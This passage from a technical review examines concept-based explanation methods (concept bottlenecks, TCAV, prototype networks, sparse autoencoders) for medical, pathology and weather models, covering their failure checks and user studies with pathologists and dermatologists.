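Verghese and colleagues prove that harm of this general kind can be arbitrarily large even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage. The proof constructs an example, so it shows that nearly meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a limit on the harm, but not how common the problem is. In their experiments, harm was associated with incomplete concept lists. Espinosa Zarlenga's training term reduced the harm when they corrected every concept, but not reliably when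 they corrected only some. Verghese and colleagues add a term that penalises any increase in error as corrections accumulate, and report that the two terms together substantially reduce the harm without making the model less accurate.

### Designs in between

A *post-hoc bottleneck* keeps an existing network frozen and replaces only its final step. The analyst trains a CAV for each concept, computes how far each image's activation lies along each CAV, and trains a small classifier on those numbers. This needs far fewer labels than a full bottleneck, but it produces a new model, so the explanations apply to that model's answers, which may differ from the original network's.

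A *vision–language bottleneck* uses text in place of labelled examples, much as TextCAVs do. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that such models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks in tests by their own developers. They also need concepts that can be put into words, and a language model that interprets those concepts correctly in a specialised field.

*Concept whitening*, by Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), changes a layer inside the network instead of adding a bottleneck. It rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then rotates them so that each concept's example images have high values along that concept's own axis. This avoids the overlap between concept directions that made the heart study's scores hard to interpret.

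Keeping the axes uncorrelated limits how closely they can match real concepts, which are often correlated. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.8, two uncorrelated axes can match them with an average correlation of at most (√1.8 + √0.2)/2, or about 0.89. The later layers also receive all the other axes, so the network can still use features that nobody has named.

A model can also learn to predict the concepts as a second task. The tumour detector could have a second output for nuclear area that shares its earlier layers with the tumour output. Koh and colleagues tried the equivalent for knees and birds, and it did better than the ordinary network on both (an error of 0.425 for the knees and 16.2% for the birds). But changing the predicted area has no effect on the tumour output, so users can't correct the answer that way. The cardiac autoencoder is another borderline case, because its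 developers shaped the latent space during training but added the concepts afterwards.

### Debugging a frozen medical model

Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, combine a post-hoc bottleneck with a vision–language model and use it to look for errors. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a linear map from a frozen medical image network to BiomedCLIP, the vision–language model that TextCAVs used for chest X-rays.
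2. Predict a set of named concepts from the mapped activations, and train a linear classifier on those concepts.
3. For each wrong answer, rank the concepts by how strongly they affect the score of the right class. Try setting the top concept to 0 or 1, then every combination of the top two, and so on until the answer is right.
4. Add the altered concept values and the right answer to the training data, and retrain only the classifier.

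Clinical experts helped choose the 34 concepts for ovarian ultrasound scans, such as solid parts and fluid in the abdomen, and reviewed predictions and corrections. The search for corrections is automatic and looks for any change that produces the right answer, whether or not the new concept value is true of the patient. For example, it might correct a diagnosis by recording fluid in the abdomen when there is none.

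The table shows the accuracy on the ultrasound scans and on 1,000 chest X-rays with five possible findings.

| Test | Existing model | Bottleneck | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, same source (164 scans) | 89.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Ultrasound, different source (644 scans) | 73.0% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 53.7% | 57.0% | 59.0% |

For the X-rays, "existing model" means a linear classifier on the frozen network's activations. On the first ultrasound test, the bottleneck's accuracy was four points below the baseline's, and retraining didn't recover the loss, although Thapa and colleagues write that the bottleneck preserves the baseline's high accuracy there. On the second test, the model correctly classified about eight more of the 644 scans after retraining.

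One would expect small gains from step 4, because the search stops as soon as the classifier gives the right answer. The classifier therefore already gets every new training example right, and retraining can only make it more confident about those examples.

The researchers also say the method separates causal concepts from spurious ones. If changing a concept's value flips the new classifier's answer, the concept affects that classifier, but this doesn't show that it causes the disease or that the original network used it. The researchers don't report how accurate the concept predictions were, and correcting a predicted value means little if that value never tracked the concept.

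### Bottlenecks for whole slides

The Digital Pathology Association's *Towards Transparent AI in Computational Pathology*, a conference abstract from October 2025, describes a concept embedding model called A-CEM. It was trained on 4,568 whole slides to predict tumour stage, the organ where the cancer began and the patient's age, and then to predict survival. A-CEM uses groups of mutually exclusive options instead of separate yes-or-no concepts, so a tumour can't be both stage I and stage III. According to the abstract, this design reduced leakage between concepts by 20%.

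A-CEM's F1 score for survival was 74%, compared with 80% for an ordinary model. Its score for tumour stage was also 74%, but this counts an answer one stage off as correct. On a four-stage scale, always answering "stage II" would count as correct for three of the four stages. Age and the organ where the tumour began are normally in the patient's record, so a doctor could correct them easily. For the same reason, they reveal little about what the model detects in the tissue.

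*Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) describes ProtoMIL, a model that uses the features of a sparse autoencoder as its concepts, so the researchers did not have to choose concepts in advance. Only 74 of the 2,048 features were ever active on 7.7 million patches of breast cancer and prostate slides. The researchers illustrated each of these with the ten patches that activated it most. A pathologist judged that 75% of the features found in the breast cancer slides, and 86% of those in the prostate slides, captured a single pathological property.

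For each slide, the score for a class is

score = b + Σᵢ Σₚ wᵢ aₚ hₚᵢ

where hₚᵢ is the strength of feature i in patch p, wᵢ is the feature's weight for the class, aₚ is the attention the model gives the patch and b is a constant. The sum splits neatly into one contribution per feature. However, a small neural network computes the attention from the same features. Removing a feature could therefore shift attention to other patches and change the score by more or less than its listed contribution.

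ProtoMIL was 90.7% accurate on the breast cancer slides and 91.6% accurate on the prostate slides, while the best of four ordinary models reached about 94% on both. On the prostate slides, three of ProtoMIL's ten most influential features represented blur or tissue borders. Sun and colleagues set the artefact features to zero and retrained. Accuracy rose to 92.6% on the breast cancer slides and stayed the same on the prostate slides, while the AUC fell by about half a point on both. The main benefit is that the model no longer uses those features, although it could still detect blur through others.

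### Prototypes and editable curves in meteorology

A prototype network bases its answer on how closely an input resembles pieces of training examples. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) calls such methods underused in science and notes that many weather and climate studies use post-hoc methods instead.

Narayanan and Bergen (2026), in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, built one that keeps separate prototypes for each variable, such as wind and outgoing heat radiation. It measures the squared distance d² between a prototype and the activation at each location, and converts it to a similarity:

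similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

With a tiny ε, a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.69 and a squared distance of 9 gives about 0.11. The network can weight each location differently. It keeps the highest value for each prototype and adds these values using learned weights.

One network was trained to identify the phase of the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of storms that travels east across the Indian and Pacific Oceans. In one example, it chose phase 3 mainly because the radiation pattern over the Indian Ocean resembled that of 30 March 2014. The network was right on 55.3% of 1,095 test days, compared with 52.5% for an ordinary network. The difference is only about 31 days, and neighbouring days look alike, so the two networks are best treated as equally accurate.

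On satellite images of land use, the prototype network was 92.6% accurate and the ordinary network 94.5%. Narayanan and Bergen also attached prototypes to an already trained network. Freezing that network preserves its original representation, but accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 91.7% when they let it adapt.

Prototypes have no names, so meteorologists have to decide for themselves what a prototype and the input pattern matched to it have in common. The network may measure similarity differently than they do.

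Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, went further and used no neural network. Their model detects overshooting tops, domes of cloud that strong updraughts push above a thunderstorm's flat top. It is an explainable boosting machine that uses each pixel's brightness, infrared temperature and texture. Texture is the same contrast statistic the breast cancer study used for nuclei. The model learns a curve for each measurement and a grid for each pair of measurements, then adds up the values from these curves and grids. Fixed formulas produce the measurements, so training can't encode extra information in them as it can in a bottleneck.

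People can also edit the curves. The team traced a spike at low values in the brightness curve to small low clouds and darker regions, so they flattened it. They also gave more weight to strong texture. The share of labelled pixels that the model detected rose from 7.0% to 14.4%, while the share of its detections that were correct fell from 51.9% to 48.7%.

These figures are hard to interpret because the labels mark all strong convection, not just overshooting tops. The original model would also have found more pixels with a lower detection threshold, and comparing that version with the edited model would show whether the edits worked any better. The edited model still confused overshooting tops with other cold, rough cloud features. Because the team could see every curve, they could tell that this confusion came from a missing measurement, probably the height of the tropopause, rather than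 a faulty rule.

### Whether to explain high-stakes models afterwards at all

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. In her view, a post-hoc explanation can't be entirely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it and make the black box unnecessary. She also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the data already consist of meaningful measurements. Mitchell and colleagues draw on her work and add that complex models can fail without warning on unusual weather, which is when forecasts matter most.

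Her first argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. A TCAV score covers only one concept, so it could be accurate without reproducing the rest of the model's behavior. But it can also be wrong without any visible sign, as the "eye" direction in the hurricane study may have been.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Bottlenecks lost no accuracy on knee X-rays, where experts had defined the answer through the concepts, but A-CEM lost six points on predicting survival, which experts had not defined that way. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies to argue that such losses are highly undesirable even in exchange for interpretability. Mitchell and colleagues, though sympathetic to Rudin, concede that their model is less accurate than more complex ones, that each new application takes considerable work, and that some tasks are too complex for an interpretable model. Global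 weather forecasting is probably one such task, because nobody has a list of concepts that would let a model reconstruct the whole atmosphere.

Rudin's position is most convincing for tasks like grading knees, where an interpretable model can match the black box. The position gives less support to bottlenecks in general, because a leaky bottleneck can mislead users just as a post-hoc score can. The table compares the options. "Hybrids" are post-hoc bottlenecks and bottlenecks with extra unnamed activations.

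| | Post-hoc vectors | Hybrids | Strict bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Examples or measurements for each concept, often a few dozen to a few hundred | From text descriptions alone to labels for the whole training set | Usually concept values for the whole training set |
| Effect on accuracy | None, because the model stays the same | Varies: a frozen network can cost several points, while extra activations can recover losses | None for knees, 2 to 7 points for birds, and more with a short concept list |
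| Faithfulness | Uncertain, and dependent on the layer and examples | Covers the named concepts but not the extra activations; a post-hoc bottleneck doesn't explain the original model | The answer depends only on the concept values, but these may leak |
| Ability to correct | Only by steering, which may change other things too | Direct, but extra activations may work against the correction | Direct, though correcting only some concepts can make the answer worse |
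| If a concept is missing | The model may use it without the explanation showing it | Extra activations can carry it unnamed; without them, accuracy may fall | Accuracy falls, or the information leaks into other concepts |

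## Checks that separate a real concept effect from an artefact

An ordinary network is not required to base its answer on named concepts, so a concept score for it is an inference that can be wrong in several ways. These errors are hard to catch in a real medical network because nobody knows which concepts it uses. *Explaining Explainability* therefore starts with Elements, a synthetic dataset of pictures of small shapes that differ in colour, texture, size and position. The researchers decide what each class depends on, such as the presence of a striped triangle, so they know which concepts an accurate network should use.

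### Concepts that a network encodes but doesn't use

A network can encode a concept without using it, so a regression that fits the concept well does not show that the concept affects the output. In their 2018 paper, Graziani and colleagues assumed that a network should not encode a concept that is irrelevant to its output, and that a regression for such a concept should therefore fit badly. As a counterexample, suppose a layer has two neurons, the second tracks the patient's age perfectly, and the rest of the network responds only to the first. A regression recovers age without error, but the gradient is (1, 0) and the age direction is (0, 1), so the concept sensitivity is zero.

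*Explaining Explainability* has a less tidy example from a network that classifies everyday photographs. Linear classifiers could detect stripes from the activations with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested. In the earlier layers, though, the TCAV scores suggested that the classes "tiger" and "leopard" were not sensitive to stripes. Only near the end of the network did the stripes direction raise both classes. (Leopards have spots, so the direction probably includes something besides stripes.)

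High classifier accuracy and a neutral score at one layer show only that the direction the classifier found has no consistent effect there. The network may still use the early information about stripes through a different direction. It computes its late layers from its early ones, so any information about stripes in the late layers must have passed through the layers with no measured effect. If painting out a tiger's stripes lowers the tiger score, the network uses the stripes, even if the early CAVs have neutral scores.

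### Concepts that overlap

In one version of Elements, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. In another version, only triangles were red, and the two CAVs were slightly similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept.

Where triangles were the only red shapes, red had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of the class definition. The researchers attribute this to the overlap between red and triangles. They argue that the network is unlikely to have used red, because it made no mistakes on the 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. But this result shows only that the network didn't need red. Every red shape in these pictures was a triangle, so the network could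 have used red as extra evidence without making mistakes. Testing the network on striped red squares, which never occurred in training, would show whether it did.

Overlap can be negative too. Each shape in Elements has only one colour, and the red CAV pointed partly away from blue and green, so a high score for red may partly mean "not blue".

The suggested check is to compute the cosine similarity between every pair of CAVs (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) and see whether the results make sense. The researchers tried this on a network that detects melanoma from photographs of skin with an AUC of 0.91. The concepts were features that dermatologists look for, such as regular or irregular blood vessels. The CAVs were only 50–65% accurate with random images as the negative set, but 60–75% accurate with images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

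The TCAV scores looked convincing with either negative set. Irregular features raised the melanoma output, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers. But with the expert-labelled negatives, the CAVs for opposite concepts were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. The CAV for regular vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vessels, and zero or less with all the others.

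The shared negative set probably caused this. Suppose skin without visible vessels has the average activation (0, 0), skin with regular vessels (3, 1) and skin with irregular vessels (3, −1). Subtracting the negatives gives two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8, because both mostly represent "vessels present". Using regular vessels as the negative set for irregular ones would give (0, −2), the distinction that matters for diagnosis. The household objects in the hurricane test caused the same kind of problem. The researchers concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores, so a result that matches textbook knowledge is not enough to show that a CAV represents its concept.

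### A worked example with a disease

In medical data, the disease is often the overlapping concept. Suppose a study includes 100 sick and 100 healthy people, and a scan feature appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. In a two-neuron layer, being sick adds 10 to the first activation, and having the feature adds 1 to the second. The network's output depends only on the first activation, so its gradient is (1, 0) and the feature has no effect on the output.

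Of the 100 people with the feature, 80 are sick, so the group's average activation is (8, 1). Of the 100 without it, 20 are sick, so that group's average is (2, 0). The difference between the averages is (6, 1), which is about 9 degrees from the disease direction (1, 0). When this vector is scaled to length one, the concept sensitivity is 0.99 for every patient, so the TCAV score is 100%.

Matching the groups on disease removes the false effect and would have kept a real one. We take 20 sick and 20 healthy people with the feature, and the same numbers without it. The group averages are then (5, 1) and (5, 0), so the difference is (0, 1) and the sensitivity is zero. If the network had used the feature and its gradient had been (1, 0.5), the matched sensitivity would have been 0.5.

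A trained classifier can do better than subtracting averages if the second neuron tracks the feature cleanly, because the classifier can then ignore the first neuron. This is less likely when the concept is faint and the disease is obvious.

Clough and colleagues used only healthy people for their heart concepts. This has the same effect as matching, although they don't present it as a check. It doesn't control for other differences, such as age.

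### Different layers and positions

*Explaining Explainability* compares a step along a CAV in one layer with a step along a CAV in a later layer. It proves that the two can have exactly the same effect for every input only if the layers in between form a linear function, apart from a pattern that repeats each time the activation moves by the length of the CAV. Ordinary layers don't meet this condition. With ReLU, for example, adding 1 to the input raises the output by 1 if the input was 3, but doesn't change it if the input was −3.

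CAVs from different layers can therefore give contradictory scores. In Elements, classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer tested, but for the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. To measure how common this is, the researchers checked whether each layer's score was above or below the average for random CAVs:

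consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the random average) − 1|

The result is 1 if every layer is on the same side, 0.5 if three out of four are, and 0 if the layers split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the network trained on everyday photographs. Even splits were rare, but 23% of the Elements results and 14% of the photograph network's were 0.5 or lower.

For the melanoma network, a ruler in the photograph raised the malignant output at one layer and lowered it at another, although the two CAVs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. An analyst who tested only one of these layers would have had no reason to doubt the result. The disagreement doesn't show which layer is right. Both may be right, since the researchers suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. They advise testing several layers and drawing no firm conclusion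 if the scores conflict.

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears. In a convolutional layer, the CAV has a separate set of weights for every position (i, j), and one can combine the weights of all the channels d there into a single number:

norm(i, j) = √(Σ_d v²ᵢⱼ_d)

A map of these numbers shows which parts of the picture the CAV depends on. In Elements, CAVs from pictures with stripes on the left had large norms on the left. They also scored high for the class "striped triangles on the left", whereas CAVs from pictures with stripes on the right often scored no differently from random ones. This difference was a real effect, because the class depended on position.

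In the skin photographs, the CAV for dark borders relied mostly on the top edge. The researchers randomly flipped the example pictures to remove any bias in them and retrained the CAVs. Accuracy improved and more of the scores became significant, but the map of where the CAV relied on the image hardly changed, so the network itself may represent borders at the top differently.

Such a map would have been useful in the hurricane study, because every picture was centred on the storm, so an eye should be near the middle. Large norms towards the edges would have suggested that the "eye" CAV also represented the surrounding cloud.

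### Changing the concept pictures

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one network twice, using concepts from two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal. The network classified photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and cornfields. The collections shared many concepts, and the researchers trained a CAV from each collection for 32 of them.

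The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, so they were almost at right angles. Poor training can't explain this, because the CAVs detected their concepts with an average AUC of about 0.9. The two for "rock" had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.83 but a similarity of −0.02. The chest X-ray vectors from two hospital collections were similarly far apart, so the problem is not limited to everyday photographs.

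Other kinds of explanation also changed with the collection used. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicted the network's answers from the labelled concepts. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when they used ADE20k, but plaything and road when they used Pascal. With Pascal, "dog" was also one of the main concepts for a cornfield. They suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

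Two CAVs at right angles can both have a TCAV score of 90%, so a low cosine similarity doesn't prove that the conclusions differ. The scores themselves need to be compared, using a second set of concept pictures, ideally from another hospital or satellite. Ramaswamy and colleagues also recommend concept pictures that resemble the network's training data.

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network recognises beds first, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many concepts were harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. The explanation for "bathroom" used the toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". They argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn.

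That condition seems too strict. Five independent cues that are each right 70% of the time give the right answer 84% of the time by majority vote, so a network could recognise bathrooms well even if it recognises each fixture poorly. Still, a hard-to-learn concept should make an analyst suspicious, and comparing the two accuracies is easy.

### Retraining the network on electrocardiograms

All of these checks can be run on a single trained network. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) also asked whether a concept's effect would remain if the network were retrained from a different random start. Their network used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to detect atrial fibrillation (AF), a disorder in which the heartbeat becomes irregular.

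The data were 84 continuous recordings, each about a day long, which the researchers cut into ten-second windows. They kept the test patients separate from the training patients, and the network reached an AUC of 0.976. The three concepts came from labels already in the data:

- irregular timing, meaning variation in the gaps between heartbeats;
- ectopic beats, meaning the share of abnormal beats in a window;
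- closeness to a change of rhythm.

They tested each concept at an early, a middle and a final layer, which gave nine combinations of concept and layer. For each combination, they trained 200 CAVs on random selections of up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without, and compared their scores with those of 200 CAVs trained on randomly labelled windows. They corrected the significance tests for the number of comparisons.

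Irregular timing is typical of AF, so an "irregular" CAV might just represent the disease, as in the worked example. The researchers therefore rebuilt every CAV using only windows without AF. Then they trained four more copies of the network with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the training data, and repeated the controlled test on each copy.

In the table, a plus means the concept significantly raised the AF output, a minus means it significantly lowered it, and "n.s." means the result was not significant. The last column includes the original network.

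| Concept and layer | Original, all windows | Original, non-AF windows | All five networks, non-AF windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing, early | + | + | 5 plus |
| Irregular timing, middle | − | − | 2 plus, 2 minus, 1 n.s. |
| Irregular timing, final | − | + | 3 plus, 2 n.s. |
| Ectopic beats, early | + | + | 5 plus |
| Ectopic beats, middle | − | − | 3 plus, 2 minus |
| Ectopic beats, final | n.s. | + | 4 plus, 1 n.s. |
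| Rhythm change, early | + | + | 2 plus, 3 minus |
| Rhythm change, middle | + | n.s. | 4 minus, 1 n.s. |
| Rhythm change, final | − | − | 2 plus, 2 minus, 1 n.s. |

The disease control left six of the nine results unchanged. Four of those six reversed in at least two of the retrained networks, even though most had p-values below 0.001 before and after the control. An analyst with only the original network would have had good statistical reason to believe all four.

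Irregular timing and ectopic beats, both at the early layer, passed every check. Jennah and colleagues also count rhythm change at the middle layer as a success, but their own rule requires a significant result in the original network, which it lacked. Classing it as inconclusive leaves two successes, four reversals and three inconclusive results. All five networks did agree on the direction of the rhythm-change effect, as they did for the two successes. If each direction were random, all five would agree on an average of one in 16 combinations of concept and layer, or about 0.6 of the nine tested. Three agreements are therefore more than expected by chance, although the nine tests are not independent because they share the same networks and data.

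The direction of the rhythm-change results is also hard to interpret because the paper calls the concept both "proximity to" and "distance to" a rhythm change.

Some of the reversals may involve very small effects. If TCAV scores vary by 0.1 from one CAV to the next, the average of 200 has a standard error of only 0.007, so a gap of 0.03 from the random CAVs would be clearly significant. The table of retrained networks gives only directions and significance, so readers can't tell whether a reversal was from 80% to 20% or from 52% to 48%. More CAVs from one network can't replace retraining, and Jennah and colleagues treat the 200 trials and the five networks as different kinds of evidence.

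The disease control may also change what a concept means. Outside AF, ectopic beats often cause irregular timing, so the "irregular" CAV from non-AF windows could partly represent ectopic beats. The researchers acknowledge that a change after the control doesn't show which version is more genuine. They also didn't control for differences between patients or recording conditions.

A reversal could mean that the networks reach the same accuracy in different ways. The original score could then still be correct, because a TCAV score describes only one network. The reversal could also mean that all five networks use the concept similarly but the CAVs are unreliable. Editing the ECGs could separate these explanations. If making the beats less regular raised the AF output in all five networks, unreliable CAVs would explain the reversal.

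In either case, the four reversed results come from five copies of one network on one dataset. That is too little evidence for a general claim about how neural networks detect AF, and Jennah and colleagues don't claim to show how common such reversals are. They also compared the concepts with two methods that score parts of the input, Grad-CAM and SHAP, and found correlations of at most 0.05. This comparison provides little evidence about TCAV, because it tests whether the size of a window's input scores varies with the amount of the concept, not whether the concept changes the output.

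### Random dictionaries for sparse autoencoders

SAEs need a different check, because one of their thousands of features may match a concept by luck. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common directions, and missing the rare ones is worrying for medicine.

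Nobody knows the true directions in a real network, so for a language model the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training was restricted. One version kept the feature directions at their random starting values and trained the rest. Another fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting value at 0.8 or more.

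On average, the soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones. When another model had to predict from a feature's description which texts would activate that feature, the soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. When a simple classifier had to detect a topic or sentiment from one feature, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. For editing one fact without disturbing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French, they were 0.73 and 0.72.

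However, a soft-frozen direction is not very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can be written as

0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (any direction at right angles to it)

so training can still give it a similarity of 0.6 with something useful. The versions with fully frozen parts are a stricter test, and they did worse on some measures. They explained about 0.6 of the variation, compared with 0.85 for a trained SAE, and scored roughly 0.6 on editing. But in one comparison, fully random directions matched the trained SAE on detecting a concept from a single feature, with 0.70 each. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will fit by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

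The satellite study by Benson and colleagues, in which learned and random dictionaries looked equally specific, shows how this happens. Suppose a feature is zero for most pixels, and we use it to separate water from an equal number of other pixels. Its AUC is then roughly

0.5 + (share of water pixels where it is active − share of other pixels where it is active) / 2

The researchers counted a match at an AUC of 0.65, which requires a gap of 30 percentage points. The average feature was active on only 1.6% of pixels, so most features matched nothing, whether their directions were learned or random. The random dictionary had more features that matched something (234 compared with 136), but the learned features together detected slightly more types of land cover (140 compared with 129) in a single run of each.

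Comparing the model with an untrained copy, as in the GraphCast study, shows which features come from the data alone, and comparing the SAE with one that has a frozen dictionary shows which scores come from sparsity and the number of features. Researchers need to make both comparisons before treating a well-named feature in a medical or weather SAE as something the model has learned.

### Checks in the three early studies

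The table covers the hurricane slides by Wendoloski and colleagues, the 2018 breast cancer paper by Graziani and colleagues, and the cardiac MRI paper by Clough and colleagues. "Not reported" means the source gives no result for the check, and the concept might well have passed it. The only reported failures are the Euler number and eccentricity, two measurements in the breast cancer study. That study also averaged its regression fits over "three reruns", but it is unclear whether this involved retraining the network.

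| Check | Hurricanes | Breast cancer | Cardiac MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with chance | Not reported | Four measurements passed; two failed with Br | Not reported |
| Several layers | Not reported | Reported for the fits, not for the scores | Not reported |
| Position in the image | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Overlap between concepts | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
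| Second set of concept examples | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Control for the predicted class | Not reported | Not reported; the concept patches had no tumour labels | Built in: all concept examples came from people without coronary disease |
| Retrained network | Not reported | Unclear | Not reported |

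## Whether concept explanations help doctors and forecasters

A concept explanation may pass every technical check and still not help the person who reads it. User studies measure four easily confused outcomes: whether people like the explanation, trust the model more, make better decisions, and notice when the model is wrong. Liking and trust are the easiest to measure because a questionnaire is enough. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists survey questions such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?", but also a study that tracked how people's trust changed as the AI made errors.

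Explanations can make a doctor trust a model more and diagnose more accurately, but catch fewer of the model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 skin lesions, each either a melanoma or a harmless mole. A doctor who sees only the model's answers follows 72 of the 80 right ones and rejects 8 of the 20 wrong ones, and so diagnoses 80 lesions correctly. With explanations, the doctor follows 76 of the right answers but rejects only 5 of the wrong ones, and so diagnoses 81 correctly.

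### Concept sliders for pathologists

Pathologists who are unsure about a tissue sample often look for similar images with a known diagnosis. Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making*, built a search tool called SMILY for this. It uses a general-purpose network to turn each image into 128 numbers, and returns the past cases whose numbers are closest to those of the new image. Pathologists can then adjust the search with sliders for concepts such as "fused glands", which help to separate grade 3 from grade 4 prostate cancer. Each slider has a CAV, v. Setting the slider to s moves the query q to

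q′ = q + sv

and the tool looks for the nearest cases again.

The sliders mostly worked as labeled. Pathologists who didn't know which results came from a slider rated how strongly the images showed the concept, and the ratings averaged 5.4 out of 7 with the slider and 2.6 without. At its maximum setting, though, the "fused glands" slider also returned some harmless connective tissue, whose small dots look like heavily fused glands.

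In the user study, 12 pathologists each assessed six prostate images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed. They used SMILY for three and a conventional tool, which lists the most similar images, for the other three. They rated the examples they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.7). They also rated SMILY as more capable (6.0 compared with 4.7), which was one of the study's measures of trust. All 12 preferred SMILY, but it did not significantly affect their accuracy or their confidence in the diagnosis.

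With only 36 diagnoses per tool, the study could have missed even a 20-percentage-point difference in accuracy, and Cai and colleagues say that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial. SMILY also let users crop the image or choose examples to search from, so the better ratings can't be attributed to the sliders alone. The network made no diagnosis, so the sliders controlled a search rather than explaining a prediction.

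Some pathologists used the tools to work out whether a strange result was the algorithm's mistake or their own. This comes close to the fourth outcome, but the study didn't measure how often they were right. The tools could also encourage confirmation bias, since a pathologist who suspects grade 4 can turn up the "fused glands" slider until grade 4 cases appear. One participant worried about putting too much personal interpretation into the search.

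### Named features of skin lesions

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested explanations of an actual diagnosis. Their system looks for features from a list dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. It is therefore a kind of concept bottleneck. The explanation names the features and outlines them.

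The 116 clinicians in the study first worked without help, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the explanation. The diagnosis alone raised their balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. The table shows the effect of adding the explanation. Its last two rows combine the published averages for predictions of high and low certainty.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
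|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence score | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Average trust score | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The change in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.34), but the clinicians agreed with the system significantly more often. When the system was wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the change in agreement was −1.2 to 10.9 percentage points. The explanations may therefore have not affected how often clinicians followed wrong answers, or they may have increased it substantially.

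Chanda and colleagues report that confidence rose by 12% and trust by 18%, while the averages in the table rise by only about 3.5%. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image, which exaggerates increases. If one score goes from 2 to 4 (up 100%) and another from 4 to 2 (down 50%), the average change is +25%, although the average score stays at 3.

The explanations also showed how certain the system was, yet clinicians trusted its uncertain predictions as much as its certain ones (6.96 compared with 6.95). This is discouraging, because a warning about uncertainty is a simple way to help someone catch an error. Experience also mattered a little. Clinicians with more practice examining magnified skin images tended to gain more from the explanations, while a group who rarely examined them lost accuracy.

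### A small gain in accuracy

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, did find an improvement. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with the AI's diagnosis and then with explanations as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), a gain of less than half an image per person. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

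The researchers suggest several reasons why this study found a gain and the earlier one didn't. The new system was more accurate, it showed only the explanation it was most confident about, and the dermatologists didn't have to rate their confidence and trust along the way.

A simpler possibility is that the dermatologists improved through practice, since they saw the explanations second, on images they had already diagnosed. The researchers reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but people can get better at a task without remembering the individual examples. A control group that diagnosed the same images twice with the plain AI would show how much of the gain came from the explanations.

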